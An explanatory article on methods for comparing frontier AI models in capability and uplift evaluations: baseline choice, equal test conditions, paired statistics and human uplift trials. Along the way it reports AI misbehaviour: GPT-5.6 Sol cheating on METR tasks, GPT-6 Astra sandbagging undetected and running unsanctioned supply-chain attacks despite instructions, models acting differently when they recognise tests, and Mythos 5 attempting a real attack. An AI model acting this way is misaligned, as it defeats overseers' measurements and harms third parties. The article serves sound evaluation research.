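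Taking "uniquely" literally gives an even stranger result if two developers release equally capable models on the same day. Neither model would be critical, because the other would be enough to enable the scenario, even though the scenario would be impossible if neither had been released. The word is useful for working out what one release changes, but poorly suited to deciding whether an ability is dangerous. Meta's lower thresholds avoid some of this problem because they refer to the level of uplift a model provides.

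Microsoft and Amazon both use moving baselines, but Microsoft's is more precise. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, which the Frontier Model Forum reports includes open-weight models. An assessor using this baseline would report an uplift of 2 points in the example. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". If "tools" includes AI models, the uplift is again 2 points or less. If it means only things like search engines and laboratory software, the uplift is 30 points.

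### Selecting a baseline

The most important criterion is relevance to the decision. An assessor can ask what the relevant users would use if the developer did not release the new model. If a company is replacing its own model, many users would stay with the old one. For an attacker who can choose any available tool, the best open-weight model is a more realistic baseline. A government that wants to know whether AI has made biological attacks easier needs a fixed baseline, because its question covers a longer period.

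The assessor needs **access** to the baseline for the full set of tests, preferably to a version with refusals removed if the assessor is measuring ability. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can get it for open-weight models. An outside evaluator may need the developer's agreement to get it, even for the candidate's predecessor.

The baseline's **known risk status** matters if the comparison must support a claim that the candidate is acceptable. In that case, a predecessor with a year of monitored use is a better baseline than an open-weight model released last week.

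**Stability over time** lets assessors repeat the comparison and see a trend. A saved copy of an open-weight model is very stable if the assessors also save the scaffold and settings. A search engine changes constantly, and a model behind a commercial service may disappear. Assessors who use a moving baseline can still save the model that was strongest on the assessment date, so others can check the result after a stronger model replaces it.

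These criteria can conflict. The strongest publicly available model may be the most relevant baseline for a release decision but the hardest to test and preserve. The best open-weight model is then a useful substitute. Because open-weight models are publicly available, the strongest public model must be at least as good at the task as the best open-weight model. If the candidate scores 2 points higher than the open-weight model under equal conditions, it can score at most 2 points higher than the strongest public model.

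### When to report two baselines

One baseline is enough for a narrow claim, such as that an update improves on the developer's previous model by less than 10 points. Assessors should report both a fixed and a moving baseline when the two could lead to different decisions. If a developer treats an uplift of 10 points as significant, the candidate in the example is well above that level compared with internet search but well below it compared with the best open-weight model. If the developer published only one of these figures, the choice of baseline would determine whether the uplift appeared significant.

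Both figures are useful for making decisions. The 2 points measure how much this release could change what novices can do if they already use the best open-weight model. The 30 points measure how much AI has raised their abilities in total, which matters for deciding what protections society needs.

Anthropic makes a related commitment in its 2026 policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. A fixed baseline cannot measure absolute risk, but it makes a large total change harder to overlook.

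A second baseline also makes sense when a moving baseline has changed since the last assessment. If last year's best open-weight model scored 25%, this year's scores 38%, and the candidate scores 40%, the candidate's uplift is 15 points over the old baseline and 2 points over the new one. Reporting both shows readers that the baseline has risen by 13 points.

Assessors could add the extra comparison without doubling the cost. They could use a trial with people to compare the candidate with internet search, where the expected difference is large, and automated tests to compare it with the open-weight model. They should report the two results separately, because a point of uplift for novices is not equivalent to a point on an automated test.

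For each baseline, the assessor should state the date, the exact model and scaffold (if any), and whether its safeguards were active. In the example, the assessor could state clearly that 10% of novices succeeded with internet search, 38% with the best open-weight model available on the test date, and 40% with the candidate.

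## Testing both models under equal conditions

Once assessors have chosen a baseline model, they need to test it and the candidate in the same way. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the tasks and scoring rules before either model runs.
2. Give both models equivalent tools, attempts and elicitation effort.
3. Test versions with comparable safeguards.
4. Run the baseline model again instead of reusing its old scores.
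5. Analyse the results task by task.
6. Report enough for other people to check the comparison.

### Tasks and scoring

The choice of tasks can change the measured gain a great deal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cyber challenges. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model. The gain ranged from zero at the Elite level to 49 percentage points at the Easy level, so the average depends on how many challenges of each level the set contains. Assessors who choose the mix after seeing the results can therefore raise or lower the average gain.

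A set of tasks is also unfair if assessors collected them because the baseline failed them. Suppose two models each solve a random half of the tasks in a field. On a set of only the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 50%, although they are equally able. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has this problem when it compares how often models refuse a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals). The jailbreaks came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the earlier models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. That helps show that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair.

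A newer model is more likely to have seen a public test in training, because its training data is more recent. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second result is better evidence of a real gain, though 20 tasks are too few to measure the gain precisely.

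Assessors can also look for contamination by comparing results on public and private tasks. A gap between the two is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination. In March, METR (2026) made this comparison for its *50% time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the model's advantage on those tasks came from a few optimisation problems, a type of work it does well elsewhere, so METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

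Scoring rules can affect results even more than the tasks do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
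| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considered none of the figures robust.

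Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for something the test wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR's standard rule for scoring cheating seems the most sensible default, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold, so the choice of rule affects its score more than an older model's. Assessors should choose a rule in advance, apply it to both models, and publish the results under the other rules if those would change which model scores higher.

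Evaluators also have to check both models equally carefully for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

### Tools, attempts and elicitation effort

A model can appear more capable because it had more attempts at a task. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 independent attempts. If assessors give the candidate 10 attempts and the baseline only one, they can measure a gain of about 55 percentage points even when the two models are identical.

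Even when both models get the same number of tokens, the size of the budget affects the result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cyber tasks to make results comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do. In its longer exercises, it also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a low limit can make a new model's lead look too small. Without the limit, however, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Assessors can avoid relying on one arbitrary limit by testing both models at several budgets and publishing all the scores.

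Both models should also have the same number of runs at each budget, or the report should say where the numbers differ. When AISI plotted several models' progress through a simulated network attack, it used 10 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 up to 100 million tokens. For the older Opus 4.5, it used 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. The comparison between the two is therefore less certain at large budgets. Readers can see this because AISI published the run counts and marked the point where they fell.

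Elicitation is harder to equalise, because the same set-up may suit one model better than another, but assessors can at least put equal effort into each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a useful procedure. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Because the two sets are separate, METR doesn't tune a model on the tasks that determine its score.

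A team could use the same development tasks for both models, spend the same number of staff hours on each, and choose each model's scaffold from a list fixed beforehand. If the team instead spends a month improving prompts for the candidate and then reuses them for the baseline, it will attribute the effect of its own work to the candidate. Conversely, running the candidate in an old scaffold built for the baseline may leave the candidate's new abilities unused. Even with equal effort, the assessors need to account separately for any gain due to the scaffold.

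A test with an error in its set-up can still be used to compare models if the error affects them all equally. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network on which AISI tested three OpenAI models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If all three had the same access, the test still shows that the newer models are better at this exercise. But it is weaker evidence that they could break into such a network from outside, and the simulation had no security staff to respond to them.

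Both Astra models reached the maximum success rate on this test, so success rates can't distinguish them. Their median times differ, at 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

### Safeguards and refusals

A developer may test one model with its safeguards and another without them, often because those are the versions available. This is a mistake, as the invented scores below illustrate. They give the share of hazardous tasks on which each model provided useful help.

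| Version tested | Baseline | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| With safeguards | 30% | 10% | −20 points |

The candidate is more capable than the baseline, but its safeguards block more of the harmful help. If the developer compared the unprotected baseline with the protected candidate, it would report a 30-point drop, which combines the change in capability with the effect of the safeguards.

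Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. They found that leading companies rarely evaluated both versions. Their argument is particularly strong for comparisons between models. In the example, the 10% figure holds only until someone gets around the safeguards. After that, the 60% figure is the relevant one, and for an open-weight model it matters from the start.

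Models can also refuse tasks in a test meant to measure ability. Suppose a candidate refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70, while the baseline refuses none and solves 50. Counting refusals as failures gives the candidate 42% and the baseline 50%. Excluding refusals raises the candidate's score to 60%, but the tasks it refused may have been the hardest. If the baseline solved 40 of the 70 tasks both models attempted, the candidate solved only two more of them than the baseline did.

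Even that comparison leaves out the 30 tasks that the candidate refused, which may be the most dangerous ones. It is better to test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Assessors who remove refusals themselves through further training should use the same method on both models and check that it hasn't damaged either model's general ability.

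### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it otherwise would. The comparison might still be valid if both models did this equally often, but there is little reason to expect them to.

Assessors often look for signs that a model recognises a test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Comparing two models this way is less reliable if one has more control over what it writes. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. Fewer signs of recognition in Astra's reasoning could therefore mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less.

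As well as reading the models' reasoning, assessors can give both models an obviously artificial version and a more realistic version of each task, and see whether the scores differ. If only the candidate's score changes, it may be recognising the artificial version as a test, which would distort the comparison, and the realistic version is the better guide. If neither score changes, the assessors have some reassurance, though both models may have recognised even the realistic version as a test.

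### Running the baseline again

OpenAI warns in the system card that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, datasets and grading methods change. OpenAI also uses the latest versions of the older models in its tables, so the same model name can have different scores on the same test in two cards.

One model name can cover several versions with quite different abilities. In spring 2026, AISI received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. People then disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at cyber tasks as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that some people were relying on tests of an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Many of the tests were also close to saturated.

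If the provider has withdrawn the baseline model, assessors can instead take a third model that was tested under the old conditions and rerun it under the new ones. If its score rises from 30% to 38%, something about the test has changed, and the baseline's old score is no longer a fair comparison. Adding 8 points to the baseline's score would be a guess, because the change might not help every model equally.

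If the baseline is still available, it makes sense to alternate the two models' runs over the same few days. Then an overloaded service or a broken tool is likely to affect both.

### Analysing the results

When both models attempt the same tasks, assessors should compare them on each task before calculating an overall difference. Suppose two models attempt 200 tasks once each:

| | Baseline solves | Baseline fails | Total |
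|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate solves** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Candidate fails** | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The candidate solves 60% of the tasks and the baseline solves 50%, a gain of 10 percentage points. The gain comes entirely from the 60 tasks on which the models differ. The candidate solves 40 of these and the baseline solves the other 20.

The *standard error* measures how much the gain would typically vary if assessors drew a new sample of tasks. For paired results, with b tasks that only the candidate solves, c that only the baseline solves and n tasks in all, it is:

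SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 + 20 − 400/200) / 200 ≈ 3.8 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points.

If the assessors ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, they would use a different formula:

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 4.9 points

The interval would then run from 0.3 to 19.7 points, which barely excludes zero. The paired interval is narrower because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts both scores in the same direction, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shift. Assessors would need about 340 separate tasks per model to match the precision of 200 shared tasks.

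Assessors can't make up for having too few tasks by running each one more times. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks produce 200 results but cover only 20 tasks, which may happen to suit one model. METR accounts for this by repeatedly resampling its data at the level of families of similar tasks, individual tasks and separate attempts. It resamples independently for each model, and the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which the models share, so assessors would have to resample both models together to measure the uncertainty in the difference between them.

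Adding tasks also helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of those 31 tasks, and estimated the times for the rest.

A shared method of analysis can still favour one model. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's results:

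p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and so gives a longer horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The error had therefore exaggerated the newer models' lead, even though METR used the same calculation for every model.

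A fitted curve can give odd results even without a mistake. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The extra successes made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Assessors who use a fitted curve should check whether another reasonable curve gives the same ranking.

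When each model is run only a few times, chance alone can produce a large difference in success rates. In AISI's results from May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. A two-sided Fisher test gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time if the models were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 in Mythos Preview's. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

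The result doesn't show that the models are equal either. Anyone who claims they are must first set a non-inferiority margin, the largest difference that will still count as no meaningful increase.

Reusing GPT-5.5's old score would have made the difference between the models look more convincing. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed the same exercise in 2 of 10 runs. Comparing 6 completed runs with 2 instead of 3 lowers the p-value from 0.37 to 0.17.

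AISI also publishes how many of the exercise's 32 steps each model completes on average. Partial progress gives more information per run than success or failure alone, so it can reveal a difference between models with fewer runs. But the exercise simulates only one network, so more runs can't show which model would do better on another.

### Comparisons by the UK and US institutes

In September 2026, AISI gave each of three OpenAI models a cyber challenge and measured how often the model attacked software outside the challenge without being asked to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block Astra from carrying out these attacks. Astra still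 occasionally completed an attack after AISI reworded the instructions to make the limits clearer.

Chance is probably not the main explanation for the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI had run each model only 48 times, the percentages would correspond to 14 runs and 3. A Fisher test would give a p-value of about 0.006, assuming the runs were independent. But runs of the same challenge may have similar results, which would weaken the evidence. The result for GPT-5.5 is less certain because AISI used a smaller subset of runs for it.

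The gap in completed attacks could reflect greater capability, greater willingness to attack, or both. AISI's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), notes that models sometimes ran out of budget before getting past the early stages. A more capable model would get further on the same budget, so it could complete more attacks even if it was no more willing to start one. Counting the runs in which a model took any action outside the challenge would come closer to measuring willingness.

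The models also received different messages in the same test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked, so they never received that reply. A clear refusal might have lowered Astra's attack rate without changing theirs. According to AISI, the main limitation is that models may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

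OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked them in the opposite order. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both findings can be correct, since OpenAI used tasks from its own coding work and AISI used cyber challenges that gave models an opportunity to attack. Neither finding supports the claim that one model is better behaved in general.

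AISI built a broader test after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack of this type during one of its evaluations in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 varied simulated scenarios in which AISI measures the same behaviour. Because the scenarios vary, an odd detail in one has less influence on the overall rate.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, works with AISI to compare foreign models with American ones. In July 2026, they jointly made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability, but the summary does not give the size of the gap.

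AISI has measured a similar gap in months. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A gap measured in months depends partly on how fast closed models improve, so it can shrink even when the difference in ability stays the same. For example, a 10-point gap is 10 months if closed models gain 1 point a month, but only 5 months if they gain 2. Testing both groups under the same conditions would show whether the gap in ability had also narrowed.

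Equal conditions can be hard to arrange because an open model may score too low if an outside company runs it badly. METR says it must find a provider that runs open models stably and correctly before testing them.

### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the assessors made it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They designed it for benchmarks but think much of it also applies to fields such as cybersecurity. The middle column below condenses their checklist, and the right-hand column extends it to a comparison of two models.

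| Subject | What STREAM asks for | What a comparison of two models also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The threat and capability tested, the results that would rule concern in or out, and an example task | The size of difference that would matter |
| Test | The number and type of tasks, the scoring method and quality checks | The same tasks and rules for both models, and whether either could have seen the tasks in training |
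| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques | These details for both models, with the budget and tuning effort each received |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | The number of tasks solved by both models, by only one and by neither, with an interval for the difference |
| Baseline | Human results, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison | Why the assessors chose this baseline model, and when they ran it |
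| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, forecasts, the time allowed for review and any disagreements | Whether the ranking changes under other reasonable scoring rules |

Reports often omit how many tasks each model solved that the other didn't, although these counts are easy to publish. Without them, readers can't calculate the paired interval. In the 200-task example, the candidate solved 120 tasks and the baseline 100. The totals would be the same if the candidate had solved every task the baseline solved and 20 more. The interval for the gain would then be 5.8 to 14.2 points instead of 2.5 to 17.5, and the counts would also show that the candidate had lost no ability on these tasks.

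STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer can satisfy it by describing a poor test thoroughly. STREAM still makes a poor test easier to spot. When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

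Assessors should also disclose who could change or block the report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

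## Measuring uplift in trials with people

Testing two models on the same tasks shows which is more capable, but not how much more a person can achieve with it. To measure that, researchers give the model to some people and not to others. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers choose at random who gets it. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled might choose the model, and the researchers would mistake their skill for uplift.

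### How a trial works

A good trial has seven steps:

1. Decide whom the participants represent, what they must do and what counts as success.
2. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting, and calculate how many people the trial needs.
3. Register the plan before starting, so that nobody can later promote the most striking result to the main one.
4. Assign participants to groups by a random procedure that the staff cannot influence.
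5. Give each group its tools and the same time, and check that people use only what they are allowed.
6. Have graders score the work without knowing which group it came from.
7. Compare the groups as assigned, including people who dropped out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues followed these steps closely in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind when it appeared in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the novices, 76 had only the internet, while 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

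Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the lesson could not favour one group. An independent statistician then assigned people using a public source of random numbers, at times registered in advance. Two coordinators who knew which group each person was in collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

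The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
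| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Active Site explains that so few people did this that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead.

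*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a template for stating a finding that includes the population, the comparison, the period and the confidence interval. For this trial, the statement would be that over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models multiplied novices' chance of completing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 compared with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes both a large fall in success and more than a doubling, so "AI gave no uplift" would be a poor summary.

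Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This is weaker evidence than the same result from a planned analysis, because they chose the method after seeing how few people finished the tasks.

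Gains on single tasks can also compound. If people became 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, they would become about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The combined analysis showed no sign of this. Its ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

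n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066² ≈ 320

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called *power*. The denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Hong and colleagues had about 77 people in each group, less than a quarter of that number. At the much higher success rates they had expected, 75 per group would have been enough. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at this starting rate is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate. Because the trial would probably miss a doubling, it cannot show that there is no uplift.

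It can still count against a very large effect, as the last row of this table shows.

| True change in success rate | Significance level | Power | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% to 13.2% | 5% | 80% | about 320 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% | 5% | 95% | about 530 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% | 0.5% | 80% | about 540 |
| 6.6% to 33% | 5% | 95% | about 55 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the 95% power in the second and fourth rows for detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They argue that missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. The 0.5% level in the third row comes from the 2026 guidelines, which reserve it for new claims about AI's effects because false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

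With a fixed number of volunteers, a stricter significance level makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, so the advice from Vaccaro and colleagues seems better for a test meant to catch dangerous uplift. They also say that researchers who claim a model is safe should show that its effect lies within limits set beforehand. If the limit were a doubling, the laboratory trial would not meet this requirement, because its interval extends to 2.62.

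Grading partial progress reduces the sample size needed, as it does in tests of models. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But partial progress is only a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is whether people finish making the virus.

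### Adding a group with an earlier model

A trial that compares the candidate with no AI cannot separate what the candidate adds from what earlier models already gave people. Researchers can separate them with a third group that uses a baseline model. Let N, B and C be the average results with no AI, with the baseline model and with the candidate:

C − N = (B − N) + (C − B)

The first difference on the right is what people could already gain from the baseline model, and the second is what the candidate adds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a different design, with three conditions that involve only one model.

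The group without AI is still useful when the main aim is to compare the two models. If people do equally well with both models, the models may be equally helpful, or the task may be one where no model makes a difference. Comparing both groups with the group without AI helps to tell which is the case.

Most trials leave out the middle group. Anthropic says it measures a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. That choice of baseline made more sense when few people had a capable chatbot.

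Cost is probably the bigger obstacle. If a baseline model raised success from 6.6% to 13.2% and the new model raised it to 16.5%, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect the difference between the two models with 80% power. Many developers do not run even the simpler trial without a baseline model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to report one. Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta, so the count may cover only the companies' newest models.

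The Anthropic trial appears in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio) |
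|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. But people without Claude averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, below the upper threshold. The lower threshold corresponded to a score of 70%, which lies within Opus 4's margin of error. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 did.

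The ratios are also very sensitive to the control group's average, which is uncertain because the group was small. If the true average were 12% instead of 25%, a score of 63% would mean an uplift of 5.3. If it were 38%, the uplift would be 1.7.

Vaccaro and colleagues list Opus 4's uplift as statistically significant and Sonnet 4's as not. Showing that Opus 4 helped people more requires comparing the two models directly. Opus 4's uplift was 21 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 38 if the ± figures are 95% intervals. Part of this difference may be because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

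The same system card gives an uplift of 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in a previous round. Deloitte had since updated its grading rubric and applied the new version to the earlier results. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 from Sonnet 3.7's own system card. If both figures describe the same trial, the new rubric lowered the uplift by about a quarter, a much larger change than the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Comparing the original 2.1 with Sonnet 4's 1.70 would then have wrongly suggested that the older model gave more uplift.

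A more recent virology protocol trial, in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compared the new model with both an earlier model and the internet alone. According to an online summary of the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, people made an average of 11.6 critical failures with the internet alone, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Another summary, *Section 2*, gives 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

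In the first set of figures, Mythos Preview users made 7.3 fewer critical failures than people without AI. Opus 4.6 accounted for 5.1 of these, and Mythos Preview added 2.2. A trial without the Opus 4.6 group would have shown only the total difference of 7.3. The comparison is fair if people used the two models in the same round of testing, but Anthropic also lists a virology protocol evaluation in Opus 4.6's system card from February. If the Opus 4.6 result comes from that earlier round, differences in the volunteers or the grading could explain part of the gap between the two models.

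### Crossover trials

In a *crossover trial*, each participant works under both conditions, and usually half of them do so in the opposite order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation due to skill. If people's scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs a fifth as many participants as a trial with separate groups, although each participant works twice.

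Someone who has used a model to understand a task cannot forget what they learned before trying it again without the model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having people switch only from working without the model to working with it. They tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, each of whom wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack.

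| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Search engine | Model |
| B | Search engine | Did not take part |
| C | Model | Did not take part |

The researchers compare group C with the first-day results of groups A and B to measure *generative uplift*, or how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch. They compare group A's second day with its first to measure *revisionist uplift*, or how much the model helps people improve an existing plan.

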